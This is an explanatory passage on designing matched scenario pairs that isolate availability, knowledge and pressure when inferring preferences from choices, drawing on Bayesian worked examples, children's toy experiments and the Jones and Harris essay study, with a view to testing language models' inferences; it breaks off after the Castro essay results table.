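# Constructing matched scenario pairs that isolate availability, information and pressure

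## What a matched scenario pair is and what it should reveal

A matched scenario pair is two short written stories in which a person makes the same choice, with the same outcome, under conditions that differ in one respect. Psychologists use such pairs to study how people infer what someone likes from what that person does, and AI researchers use them to test whether AI systems make the same inferences. The method relies on the fact that a choice shows what someone wants only if they had alternatives, knew of them and were free to take them.

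Suppose that Ana takes tea in her office canteen, drinks it and goes back to her desk. There are at least four ways to tell this story:

1. Coffee was also there, Ana knew it, and nobody minded which she took.
2. The coffee had run out.
3. Coffee was there, but Ana did not know.
4. Coffee was there and Ana knew it, but her manager told her to take tea.

Ana ends up with tea in every version. In the first, a reader has some reason to think she prefers tea to coffee. In the second and third, the reader has no such reason, and in the fourth, whether there is one depends on how Ana responds to her manager.

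The difference also matters outside canteens. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that social networking sites use people's past behaviour to select the stories, advertisements and contacts they display. A system that learns from choices this way without accounting for what else the person could have done can easily misjudge that person's preferences.

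### The parts of a scenario

A scenario of this kind has five parts. The choice is what the person does, and the outcome is what happens as a result. Availability is the set of options the person could actually have taken. Knowledge is the set of options the person was aware of and what they knew about them. Pressure is an order from other people to make a particular choice, or a penalty they attach to not making it.

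A constraint is any pressure, or any limit on availability or knowledge, that could explain the choice without a preference. In the version without a constraint, the free-choice baseline, Ana could have had coffee, knew she could, and would have faced no penalty for taking it.

| Version | Choice and outcome | Availability | Knowledge | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-choice baseline | Takes tea, drinks it, returns to desk | Tea and coffee | Knows of both | None |
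| Coffee ran out | Same | Tea only | Knows what is there | None |
| Coffee unnoticed | Same | Tea and coffee | Knows only of tea | None |
| Manager's order | Same | Tea and coffee | Knows of both | Manager says to take tea |

The two scenarios in a matched pair differ in exactly one of availability, knowledge and pressure. Each constrained version of Ana's story therefore forms a pair with the baseline. The version where the coffee ran out and the version where Ana failed to notice the coffee are not a matched pair, because they differ both in what was on the counter and in whether Ana was right about it.

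Availability and knowledge are easy to confuse, since a person can't choose an option that is missing or one she doesn't know about. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a robot watching someone shop. The shop stocks an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts in it. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes that she saw both, and concludes that she values the packaging and is happy to pay more for fewer peanuts. Freedman and her co-authors call the options a person could have chosen the choice set, and they exclude options the person never noticed. A scenario based on this example would need to state separately what was on the shelf and what the shopper saw.

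A person can also believe in an option that does not exist. In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. If the person thought the noodle shop was open, the detour may be a failed attempt to eat noodles. If the person knew it was closed, the same detour is no evidence about whether they like noodles, and may have been a way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. If the writer does not state what the person believes, readers will make different assumptions about it.

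The scenario also has to rule out Ana going without a drink. If she was free to do that, then taking tea when the coffee has run out shows at least that she likes tea better than nothing, since someone who only cares for coffee might have walked away. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, handled the same problem in stories about children choosing toys by having a teacher say that the child has to pick one. For Ana, it is enough to state that she always has a hot drink at eleven, provided that every version includes this.

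### Why the outcome must stay fixed

Suppose the tea cures Ana's headache in one version and upsets her stomach in the other. Her choice is the same, but readers now have a second reason to judge it differently.

Outcomes strongly affect judgments of this kind. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 online participants a story about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, with no other difference between those two versions. Participants who read of a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations better, depending on who had made it. The difference was still 0.64 among those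 who said that people should ignore outcomes.

These participants rated the quality of a decision, not the preference behind it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Ana. However, the outcome also changed their answers when Aiyer and colleagues asked whether most people would decide the same way. That question is closer to the present problem, because inferring what one person wants always depends partly on what the reader thinks most people would do.

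Baron and Hershey (1988), who ran the original version of this experiment, give another reason to hold the outcome constant. An outcome can be relevant when it tells the judge something about what the decision-maker knew. If Ana spits out her tea because someone has put salt in the urn, readers learn that she did not know about the salt. The writer meant to change only the availability of coffee, but also changed what readers think Ana knew.

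### What an ideal observer concludes

How much should a reader's opinion change between the versions? One way to answer is to imagine an ideal observer, a reasoner who has the relevant probabilities and combines them correctly. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(prefers tea | takes tea) = P(takes tea | prefers tea) × P(prefers tea) ÷ P(takes tea)

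The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the overall chance that Ana takes tea, which is the chance that she prefers tea and takes it plus the chance that she prefers coffee but takes tea.

We assume the observer starts with no idea which drink Ana prefers, so the prior (the probability before any evidence) that she prefers tea is 0.5. We also assume that people usually take the drink they prefer, but sometimes take the other because its queue is shorter or they want a change. When Ana is free to choose, she takes tea with probability 0.9 if she prefers tea and 0.1 if she prefers coffee.

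In the free-choice baseline, the chance that she prefers tea and takes it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The chance that she prefers coffee but takes tea is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total chance that she takes tea is therefore 0.50, and the posterior probability that she prefers tea, given that she took it, is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9.

When the coffee has run out, Ana takes tea whichever drink she prefers, so both conditional probabilities are 1. The calculation becomes (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5, which is the probability the observer started with. The same holds if there is coffee but Ana doesn't know it, since she can't pick an option she doesn't know about. In both cases her choice gives the observer no evidence about which drink she prefers, though she may still prefer one. An observer who started at 0.7 because most of Ana's colleagues drink tea would stay at 0.7.

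The manager's order requires one more number. Let q be the probability that Ana obeys regardless of her preference. With probability 1 − q she disregards the order and chooses as she would have done anyway. This gives:

P(takes tea | prefers tea) = q + (1 − q) × 0.9

P(takes tea | prefers coffee) = q + (1 − q) × 0.1

For q = 0.5, the first is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the second is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.475 and 0.275, which add up to 0.75. The posterior is 0.475 ÷ 0.75 = 0.63. The same steps for q = 0.2 give 0.46 ÷ 0.60 = 0.77, and for q = 0.8 they give 0.49 ÷ 0.90 = 0.54.

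| Version | Chance of tea if Ana prefers tea | Chance of tea if Ana prefers coffee | Posterior that she prefers tea | Constraint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Order, q = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Order, q = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Order, q = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Coffee absent or unknown | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

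The constraint effect in the last column is the preference rating in the free-choice baseline minus the rating in the constrained version. It grows as the constraint tightens, but an order removes all the evidence only if Ana is certain to obey it.

How strongly Ana's choice of tea suggests that she prefers it depends heavily on an easily overlooked figure, the chance that she would take tea if she preferred coffee. A reader who considered only how likely a tea lover was to take tea would see that probability rise from 0.90 to 1.00 as the constraint tightens, and would wrongly conclude that taking tea in a canteen with no coffee is the best possible evidence for a love of tea.

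When people infer a preference from a choice, they seem to consider both how likely the choice was for someone with that preference and how likely it was in any case. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular item. In the group whose items were sweets, a full Bayesian calculation, which considers both likelihoods, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' rankings (1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse). The correlation was −0.51 for a rule that considered only how likely the choice was for someone who liked the item best.

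We can estimate q from figures for a comparable instruction, since nobody has measured it for canteen tea. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, cite a study in which about 67% of students complied when researchers told them to write an essay in favour of a controversial policy. Participants in another experiment assumed that 85% would comply. In Ana's canteen half of the people take tea without an order, so compliance of 67% corresponds to q = 0.34 and compliance of 85% to q = 0.70. The posteriors are then 0.70 and 0.57. If fewer than half of the students would have written such an essay unprompted, which is likely for a controversial policy, the matching values of q are higher. Either way, the choice is still some evidence of preference. In Walker and colleagues' model, an observer should discount the choice almost completely only when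 more than 98% of people would comply.

The exact figures also depend on how pressure works. The derivation above assumes that the order either overrides Ana's preference or has no effect on it. Walker and his co-authors instead treat pressure as a weight that adds to the preference. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar. On a scale where the average visitor's generosity is 0, an ideal observer puts the donor at 0.39 if there was no pressure and at 0.08 if a staff member guilt-tripped them. The estimate rises to 0.75 if the visitor gave despite circumstances that strongly discouraged it.

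The two accounts give noticeably different posteriors in Ana's case. Suppose the order is strong enough that someone with no preference would comply 88% of the time, which is the strength Walker and his co-authors assume for an instruction to write an essay. If the order works as a switch, the posterior is 0.55. If it adds to the preference, the posterior is 0.69. Both values lie between the free-choice value of 0.9 and the uninformative 0.5, and on both accounts a stronger order means a lower posterior. The direction and ordering are therefore safe predictions, but the exact value depends on which account is right.

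### What a pair can show about an AI system

A researcher needs to give a language model both versions of a pair to see whether the model's preference rating drops when the constraint appears, and whether it drops as much as people's ratings do.

Three readers who see only the version with the manager's order could all put the probability that Ana prefers tea at 0.7, but for different reasons. The first believes that 70% of people prefer tea and that nobody disobeys a manager. The second has no view about how many people prefer tea and thinks the order would override Ana's preference one time in three. The third says 0.7 about anyone holding a cup of tea. In the free-choice baseline, the first reader would answer 0.95 and the second 0.9, while the third would still answer 0.7, having never taken the order into account.

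A system can also get a single scenario right by mistake. If the coffee has run out, a system that ignores constraints will say that Ana prefers tea, and it will be right if she happens to. Freedman and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of robots that learn from human demonstrations. A robot with a false idea of the person's options sometimes did better than one with a correct idea, because the error had made it more confident of something true. In other cases the error did serious harm. In one simulation the person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected another route that avoided the lava, and its conclusions about her preferences were badly wrong. An evaluator who looks at one case at a time may see only those where the error happens to help.

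Some evidence suggests that language models read too much into choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B reports of how people chose between them. In one study, people took 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits because they gave up money to have them. In the next, people took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who wanted more money would. The models then had to choose between a lottery that paid out in either currency and a safe sum in one of them. They leaned towards the currency that people had supposedly favoured, even when the reported choices could not have revealed a liking for it.

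The two studies together work much like a matched pair, with only the amounts swapped. The result needs some caution because both prompts said that people "tend to treat them differently" and used the word "prefer", so the wording suggested a preference even where the numbers did not. Yechiam and Tarabeih also measured what the models chose for themselves, which is not quite the same as asking them what other people want. Both models are also well behind the current generation.

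### Two standards of correctness

Before running a test, a researcher has to decide whether the correct answer is the ideal observer's, which follows from stated probabilities, or the one people actually give. The two often agree, as the correlation of 0.98 shows, but a system can meet one standard while failing the other.

Even in that study, the students' rankings differed consistently from those of the Bayesian model, which estimated how much the chooser liked a particular item. Some of the 47 choices offered only one option, and others offered several options that all included the item. Neither kind of choice shows whether the chooser likes the item, and the model ranked them equally, but the students ranked the single-option choices lower. Jern and colleagues suggest that a lone option makes it obvious that no real choice took place. A language model that copied the Bayesian ranking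 perfectly would be more consistent than the students but would match their judgments less well.

The ideal observer's answer is also open to dispute. Many social psychologists have held that acting under orders reveals nothing about what a person thinks. They use the term correspondence bias for the error of inferring an attitude from behaviour that the situation is enough to explain. By that standard, the correct answer under the manager's order is always 0.5, and a reader who says 0.63 is biased. Walker and his co-authors reply that this is only right if orders always work. For an observer who thinks the manager's order overrides Ana's preference half of the time, 0.63 is correct.

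Walker and his co-authors also concede that the classic results have another possible explanation. People might wrongly assume that everyone obeys, and then fail to draw the conclusion that follows from it. The two errors together would produce the same ratings as sound reasoning. They prefer the simpler account, but ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. A researcher can help determine this by asking readers directly how likely someone who preferred coffee would be to obey, then comparing each reader's rating with the posterior that follows from that reader's own assumptions.

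A test of whether an AI system reads constrained choices as people do has to use people's ratings as the standard. The ideal observer is still useful for checking the text. If human readers rate Ana's preference for tea higher under the order than in the free-choice baseline, the most likely explanation is a fault in the story. Keeping the spread of human answers as well as the average is also useful, because a system that matches the average of two disagreeing groups agrees with neither. Evans and his co-authors found that people gave quite different explanations for the same short series of actions.

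### Four threats to a matched pair

A pair can differ in exactly one condition on paper and still mislead. There are four main ways for this to happen:

- Surface cues: a word such as "only" or "ordered" may predict the expected answer, so that a system can get it right without following the story.
- Unintended changes of belief: the manager's order may lead readers to suspect that the coffee is bad, which violates information equivalence, the requirement that both versions leave the reader with the same beliefs about everything except the manipulated condition.
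- Wrong constraint strength: the writer has a firm order in mind (q = 0.8) and readers imagine a friendly suggestion (q = 0.2), so that a sensible rating of 0.77 looks like a failure to discount.
- Order and position effects: the answer may depend on which version the reader saw first, or on which drink the text names first.

Order effects can be large. Amemiya and colleagues told children aged 5 to 12 three stories in a row, each about a different child who took the toy within reach while another toy sat on a shelf that was too high. On the first story, 38% of the children declined to infer a preference and gave the shelf as their reason. By the third story, this had fallen to 11%. Children who first heard two stories about a free choice became more sensitive to the constraint. Adults who see both versions of a story can also remember their first rating and repeat it, as some of Baron and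 Hershey's participants reported doing. With a language model, it is easy to prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones by opening a new session for every run, as Yechiam and Tarabeih did. But a new session doesn't remove any effect of which drink the text names first.

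## The toy experiments: an option that is missing, unseen or off limits

Developmental psychologists have varied availability, knowledge and pressure in experiments with toys. A child watches a puppet or a person take a toy and then indicates which toy that character likes. The action stays the same in every version while the circumstances change, so these experiments are matched pairs that are acted out instead of written. Small details of the staging often change the child's answer, and a writer of scenarios can learn as much from them as from the main results.

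### Availability by degrees

Ana's canteen either has coffee or doesn't, but availability can also vary by degrees. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, varied it this way while keeping the choice the same. They showed 3- and 4-year-olds a puppet called Squirrel, who looked into a box of toys and took out five of one type, such as five red discs. Each child saw one of three boxes. The first held only red discs, the second held half red discs and half blue flowers, and the third held 18% red discs and 82% blue flowers.

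The experimenter then put three toys in front of the child and asked for the one that Squirrel liked. The three were a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder that had not been in the box. After a second round with different toys, each child had a score from 0 to 2, the number of times they picked the type that Squirrel had taken. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), which later modelled the results mathematically, gives the average scores. The last column below is simple arithmetic that treats each pick as independent of the others.

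| Share of the box that was the chosen type | Average score out of 2 | Chance of five in a row for a puppet with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | Certain |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1 in 32 |
| 18% | 1.67 | About 1 in 5,300 |

A child picking at random among the three toys would score 0.67 on average.

The last column shows why taking five discs is stronger evidence that Squirrel likes discs when discs are rare. Any Squirrel would get five discs from a box that holds only discs. A Squirrel with no preference picks at random, so he is unlikely to get five discs from a mixed box. The rarer the discs are, the harder it is to explain his choice without a liking for them. The ideal observer reasons the same way about Ana's tea.

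A graded manipulation is a series that presents one condition at several strengths. For Ana, this could be a tray of ten filled cups. All ten hold tea in the first version, five hold tea and five hold coffee in the second, and two hold tea and eight hold coffee in the third. The text has to make it plausible that someone with no preference would take the nearest cup, because if Ana first decides between tea and coffee and then looks for a cup, it makes no difference whether the tray holds five coffees or eight. The effect should also be smaller than Kushnir's, since a person with no preference would take tea from the last tray one time in five, which is far less surprising than Squirrel's five discs.

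Much younger children make a similar distinction. In a second experiment, Kushnir and colleagues had an adult take five toys of a type that made up either 18% or 82% of a box. Children aged 18 to 24 months inferred a preference only when the type was scarce, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. Lucas and colleagues cite a study by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds saw an actor take a boring toy six times. The infants later offered a boring toy over an exciting one in 44% of cases if the actor could have taken plenty of exciting toys instead, but in only 9% if all the available toys had been boring. In *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) concluded from how long infants looked that even 10-month-olds attend to this kind of statistical information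 about people.

### Mood, habit and company

The adult in the toddler experiment played equally happily with the toys from either box, so Kushnir and colleagues could conclude that the children were not simply responding to the adult's repeated choices, time spent with the toys or visible enjoyment.

If the mood had varied, it would probably have affected the answers. Balakrishnan (2012), in *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains*, had a puppet armadillo say "yay!" or "yuck!" as it took each toy. She concluded that the 64 children, aged three to five, took account of both the mix in the jar and the exclamation. The evidence on the exclamation is weak, since there were only 16 children in each group and its overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). But in a pilot study for Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022), *The Role of Alternatives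 in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, children judged whether a character liked a toy by looking at her face, so the main study showed her facing away.

In a written scenario, "gladly", "with a shrug" and "settled for" show how a character feels about a choice, as a facial expression would. The writer should leave them out of every version.

Words about habit also need care because they can suggest a preference. Lucas and colleagues report an experiment in which 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet chose B more often than A, but 86% of the children said it preferred A, so they were paying attention to how consistently it chose. If Ana takes tea "as usual" in one version and just takes tea in the other, the first version gives extra evidence of a preference because it describes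 a consistent record of choices.

Other people's choices also affect what observers infer. A later experiment used the same three mixes of toys and varied how many characters made the selection. When one character took the toys, preschoolers treated this as a sign of what that character liked. When two characters took the same type, the children expected others of the same kind to like it as well. If the type made up only 18% of the box, they extended the preference even to characters of a different kind. So Ana's colleagues should not be drinking tea in the background, because readers may then conclude that the canteen's tea is good rather than conclude something about Ana.

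The same experiment is a reason not to expect the effect to change smoothly with the proportion. In its main part, where the demonstrator made the same selection twice, the proportions did not have the effect that Kushnir and her co-authors had found. The researchers then tested another fifty 3- and 4-year-olds with a single demonstration. The average scores were 1.22 for the 18% box, 0.63 for the 50% box and 0.88 for the 100% box. The rarest type still stood out, but the 50% box scored below the 100% box, the reverse of the expected order, and neither score differed reliably from chance. A writer who wants a graded manipulation should therefore space the strengths widely and check with human readers that each step changes the rating.

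### A worse toy, and three reasons for taking it

Squirrel took five toys. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016) asked what people conclude when a character takes just one, which is closer to Ana's situation. In each of their three experiments, a character took a worse toy instead of a better one, which was larger and more colourful.

The first experiment had no constraint. Children aged three and four saw the character either take the worse toy or take neither. They were more likely to say she preferred the worse toy if she had taken it.

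The version in which the character takes nothing is worth copying because it measures what readers believe before they see any choice. For Ana, researchers would tell readers that tea and coffee were both on the counter and ask which she prefers. Suppose readers put her preference for tea at 60 out of 100 in this version, at 85 in the free-choice baseline and at 65 when the coffee has run out. Her free choice added 25 points and the missing coffee removed 20 of them, so readers discounted the choice almost fully. Without the first rating, a researcher might see the 65 and conclude that readers had largely ignored the constraint.

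The second experiment added a physical constraint by putting the better toy out of reach. In *Emphasizing others' persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2023) summarise the result as an adult-like understanding by age five. They put the effect at 1.11 standard deviations, which is large, and say that this study and a similar one had 16 to 20 children in each condition. Groups of that size can detect a large effect but are too small to measure it precisely.

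The third experiment compared three reasons why the character might have left the better toy: she physically could not get it, she lacked knowledge she needed, or it belonged to someone else. These correspond roughly to availability, knowledge and pressure, if we count the owner's disapproval as a penalty.

| Why the character left the better toy | 5- to 6-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constraint | Took it into account | Took it into account |
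| Lack of knowledge | Had difficulty seeing why it mattered | Took it into account |
| Someone else's property | Took it into account | Were not influenced by it |

Pesowski and colleagues conclude that people have several specific ideas of constraint rather than one general one, and that a person can be sensitive to some but not others.

It is less clear why ownership did not influence the adults. They may have assumed that anyone who really wanted the toy would ask its owner. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that children see physical barriers as absolute and social ones as possible to get round, and the adults may have thought of ownership in the same way. But the children in the third experiment did take ownership into account, so this cannot fully explain their responses.

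Anyone building a test has to measure the human answer separately for each constraint. A test writer relying on logic alone would probably expect adults to treat another person's toy much like a toy on a high shelf, and would mark an AI system wrong for answering as adults do. The researcher should also report the results separately. The 5- to 6-year-olds and the adults each took two of the three constraints into account, so a combined score would make them look alike even though they disagree about both knowledge and ownership.

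### Not knowing, and not being allowed

The experiments use different forms of ignorance. For our purposes, the infant studies by Luo and Baillargeon isolate ignorance most cleanly. In every version, the infant can see both objects and watches an agent make the same reach. The only difference is whether the agent can see the object she doesn't reach for.

A written scenario also has to tell the reader something the character doesn't know. One version can read "There was a pot of coffee behind the urn, where Ana could not see it", and its match "There was a pot of coffee beside the urn, where Ana could see it". The coffee is present in both. If the text left it out, readers would assume there was none, and the item would test availability instead.

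Amemiya and colleagues used another form of ignorance in their study of persistence, which cites Pesowski's experiments. A girl called Cody sees a multi-coloured ball locked in a clear box. There is a ring of keys, but she does not know which one opens the box, so she takes a plain yellow ball instead. Cody knows that the better ball exists, where it is and what it looks like, and she could find the right key by trying them one at a time. Only 17% to 20% of the 120 students who read this story said that it would have been "really hard" for her to get the ball, whereas in an earlier group 54% to 77% said so of a ball on a high shelf.

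A scenario like this tests readers' views about effort as well as knowledge. If it resembles the one Pesowski and colleagues used, the children's trouble with knowledge may partly come from the keys. An unnoticed coffee pot avoids this problem, because nobody tries to get something they don't know about.

Younger children do seem to understand that ignorance limits what a person can do, at least in their own case. In *Developing Notions of Free Will* (Chernyak, Kushnir and Wellman, 2010), an experimenter drew a shape either in full view of a child or behind a sheet of paper. The child then drew something, saw the experimenter's shape if it had been hidden, and said whether he or she could have drawn it. Of 22 children with an average age of nearly five, 12 said yes when the shape had been visible and 8 when it had been hidden, a difference too small to be conclusive. In a simpler version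 with 26 slightly younger children, the numbers were 17 and 9.

These children had to judge their own freedom rather than someone else's preference. A reader can get one of these judgments right and the other wrong, so a test can ask for both. If a reader says that Ana could not have had coffee but still rates her preference for tea as highly as in the free-choice baseline, the reader has understood the scenario but failed to use it. If the reader says that she could have had coffee, the problem is more likely to be the text. The question about freedom also needs its own baseline, because 9 of the 26 children did not say that they could have drawn the shape even when it had been in plain view.

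Chernyak and colleagues also compared several kinds of pressure, with 15 children who each drew a shape for four puppets in turn:

- When one of the shapes would have made the puppet cry, 13 children said they could not have drawn it.
- When the puppet had announced a rule, 9 said they could not have drawn anything else.
- When the puppet had said that all the other boys and girls drew the same shape, 13 said they could not have drawn anything else, but only 2 gave the other children as the reason.

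The sample is tiny, but the differences suggest that pressure shouldn't be treated as a single thing. If a manager's order produces a constraint effect, the writer can't assume that a colleague's hurt feelings will produce the same one. Answers also carried over between puppets. Some children gave the crying puppet's kind of reason for a different puppet, and all of these children had met the crying one first.

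### When readers overlook a constraint

In the high-shelf stories that Amemiya and colleagues used in their study of 133 children, most children did not discount a choice when the alternative was out of reach, though most older children should do so easily if five-year-olds do. The share who discounted it fell from 24% in the first story to zero in the third among children aged eight and under, and from 53% to 24% among older children.

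By the third story, some children were saying that the girl could have asked the teacher for help if she had really wanted the other toy. The story says she cannot reach it, but these children thought she could have got it if she wanted it enough. Amemiya and colleagues object that it is still unwarranted to infer that she preferred the toy she took, because a girl who liked both equally would also take the nearer one. That is a good argument against a firm conclusion, but if she could have asked for help, her choice makes it less likely that she strongly preferred the toy on the shelf. A slightly higher rating for the toy she took would therefore be reasonable.

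The writer can avoid this argument by making the alternative absent. Extra effort is less likely to get Ana a coffee if "the coffee had run out" than if "the coffee machine was two floors up". If the scenario needs an alternative that is possible but difficult, the writer should treat the difficulty as a weaker constraint and expect partial discounting.

However, children also had trouble with another set of stories, in which there was only one toy on the shelf. On both the first and third stories, only 27% of children declined to infer a preference and pointed to the lack of another toy. Amemiya and colleagues had expected this version to be obvious. They suggest that children who aren't invited to think about an alternative fixate on the one toy present and assume that people like what they have. Scores were low even though the girl had to pick a toy, which matters for the Squirrel experiment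 too. Lucas and colleagues had noticed that children given the box of identical toys chose that type slightly, but not significantly, more often than the model predicted. They proposed that this was because Squirrel had been free to take nothing, and predicted that the tendency would disappear if he had to choose. The one-toy stories suggest that a compulsory choice may not be enough to remove it.

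The wording may also have contributed. In the high-shelf stories, the second toy appears before the girl chooses. In the one-toy stories, the child first sees the second toy when the experimenter asks whether the girl likes her own toy more. The child then has to work out that the girl never had the chance to take the other one. A written scenario should therefore mention the missing option before the choice, as in "The coffee had run out, and Ana took tea." If the scenario is "There was tea, and Ana took some," the reader first learns about the coffee from the question.

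In the conference paper, Amemiya and colleagues report that children who first heard about two free choosers had about four times the odds of mentioning the constraint as children who had seen only constrained characters. Hearing about free choosers first also made children less willing to infer a preference, particularly in the high-shelf stories. Seeing a free choice seems to remind children that things could have been arranged differently.

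A reader who sees the free-choice baseline before the constrained version gets this same reminder, so the constraint effect will be larger than for someone who sees only the constrained version. Each human reader should therefore see only one version of a given story, and the order of unrelated stories should vary from reader to reader. The same rules should apply to an AI system so that the comparison with human readers is fair.

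The conference paper and the later journal article appear to describe the same 133 children, but the conference paper reports that seeing free choosers helped older children more, while the journal article reports that the benefit did not depend on age. The analyses differ mainly in scoring. The first treated the child's answer and reason separately, and the second combined them. Anyone who asks a language model for both a rating and an explanation faces the same choice, and should make it before looking at the data.

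### Stereotypes and stories of determination

*Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* reports how 246 children aged 5 to 10 interpreted constrained choices, such as a girl playing with a doll. Most of the children disregarded the constraint and inferred a preference. Children aged 5 and 6 did this about equally for stereotypical and gender-neutral choices, while those aged 9 and 10 did it more often when the choice fitted the stereotype.

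The older children may have stopped thinking about the constraint because the stereotype already explained the girl's choice. Or they may have believed from the start that girls like dolls, and so could discount the choice completely and still say that this girl likes them. A version in which the girl makes no choice would help separate these explanations, since it measures the stereotype on its own.

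Stereotypes are easier to keep out. The character's name, job, age and nationality should give no hint about which option she would like. A choice between tea and coffee, for example, rules out some English and Italian characters. The writer should also produce a second set of stories in which Ana takes coffee and the tea is missing. Swapping incidental features in this way, so that they cannot produce the effect, is called counterbalancing. Balakrishnan counterbalanced the types of toy in the jar, their order in the display box and which set each child saw first.

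Stories about other people's persistence are a less obvious influence. In the 2023 study, Amemiya and colleagues gave participants two short stories before the test story, in which Cody takes a plain yellow ball from a low shelf while a larger, multi-coloured ball sits out of reach. The earlier stories came in four kinds: two other girls either jumped for a better toy and got it, jumped and failed, took the worse toy without trying, or took the worse toy when both were within reach. Participants then answered whether Cody likes the yellow ball more than the multi-coloured one. A separate group of students answered the same question about the locked box. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

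| What the other girls did | Children, high shelf | Students, high shelf | Students, locked box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped and got the better toy | 71% | 46% | 47% |
| Jumped and failed | 61% | 53% | 67% |
| Took the worse toy without trying | 42% | 6% | 20% |
| Took the worse toy when both were in reach | 23% | 9% | 13% |

Cody's story is identical within each column, yet the share of students who inferred a preference from the high-shelf story ranged from 6% to 53%. The effect also appeared in the locked-box story, although no one in the earlier stories had faced a locked box.

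Children inferred a preference about as often when two girls jumped for the ball and failed as when the attempts succeeded. Yet after the failures, 90% said that it would have been really hard for Cody to get the ball, compared with 45% after the successes. If children had judged only by how strong the constraint was, the failures should have made them less willing to infer a preference. Amemiya and colleagues think that any story of effort, successful or not, teaches the listener that people who want something try to get it, so the listener concludes that Cody, who does not try, is content with the yellow ball.

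This is a problem for the ideal observer as a description of people, because the model predicts that a stronger constraint lowers the rating. For both children and students, how hard they thought the task was had no measurable relation to whether they inferred a preference. But these answers alone don't adequately test the idea.

The question about difficulty offered only two answers, "a little hard" and "really hard", which may be too coarse to detect a relation. The study was exploratory, and all the adults were students at one university. Still, the study gives a good reason to check that a graded manipulation changes readers' ratings as well as how severe they think the constraint is.

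The writer should leave out effort altogether. Ana's story should not include a colleague who walked across town for coffee, even if he came back without any, or a remark that Ana "didn't bother" to look for some.

### How to ask the question

The toy experiments used two kinds of question, so the same percentage can mean different things. Pesowski and colleagues and Kushnir's team asked children to pick the toy that the character liked. If there are two toys and no child infers a preference, the children have to guess, and each toy gets about 50% of the answers. Amemiya and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about whether the character likes the chosen toy more than the other. If nobody infers a preference, the share of yes answers should be zero.

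The yes-or-no question lets people decline to infer anything, but "no" is ambiguous. It can mean that the choice reveals nothing, or that Cody would rather have had the multi-coloured ball, which is a natural reading when one ball is plainly better. Only 6% of students said yes after the stories without effort, which may reflect the appeal of the better ball as much as attention to the shelf. The study reports no answers for a Cody who could reach both balls, so it does not measure a constraint effect.

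A rating scale avoids both problems. One end means that Ana certainly prefers coffee, the other that she certainly prefers tea, and the middle that the reader cannot tell. Readers who draw no conclusion can choose the middle instead of guessing, and those who believe she would rather have had the missing drink can choose a rating on that drink's side.

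## The assigned essay: the same text written freely or on instruction

Most of the toy experiments limited what a character could reach or see. To study pressure, social psychologists have more often used essays. Readers see an essay that argues one side of a controversy, learn whether the writer or someone in authority chose that side, and then estimate what the writer really thinks. Jones and Harris (1967) reported the best-known of these experiments in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. Psychologists still disagree about whether the readers made a mistake.

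### One exam answer and three exam questions

Jones and Harris gave 51 students at Duke University a booklet containing an exam answer of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. The answer either defended Castro's Cuba or criticised it. Above it was the exam question, in one of three forms:

- Write a short criticism of Castro's Cuba.
- Write a short defence of Castro's Cuba.
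- Write a short essay either defending or criticising Castro's Cuba.

The first two questions specified which side to take, and the writer always complied. The third let the writer choose, so it provides the free-choice baseline. The defence and the criticism each kept the same text whether the question required that side or only allowed it.

The students then predicted how strongly the writer would agree with ten statements about Cuba. Total scores could range from 10, the most hostile to Castro, to 70, the most favourable.

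| Essay | Writer chose the side | Instructor chose the side | Constraint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 | 15.52 |
| Criticism of Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 | 5.49 |
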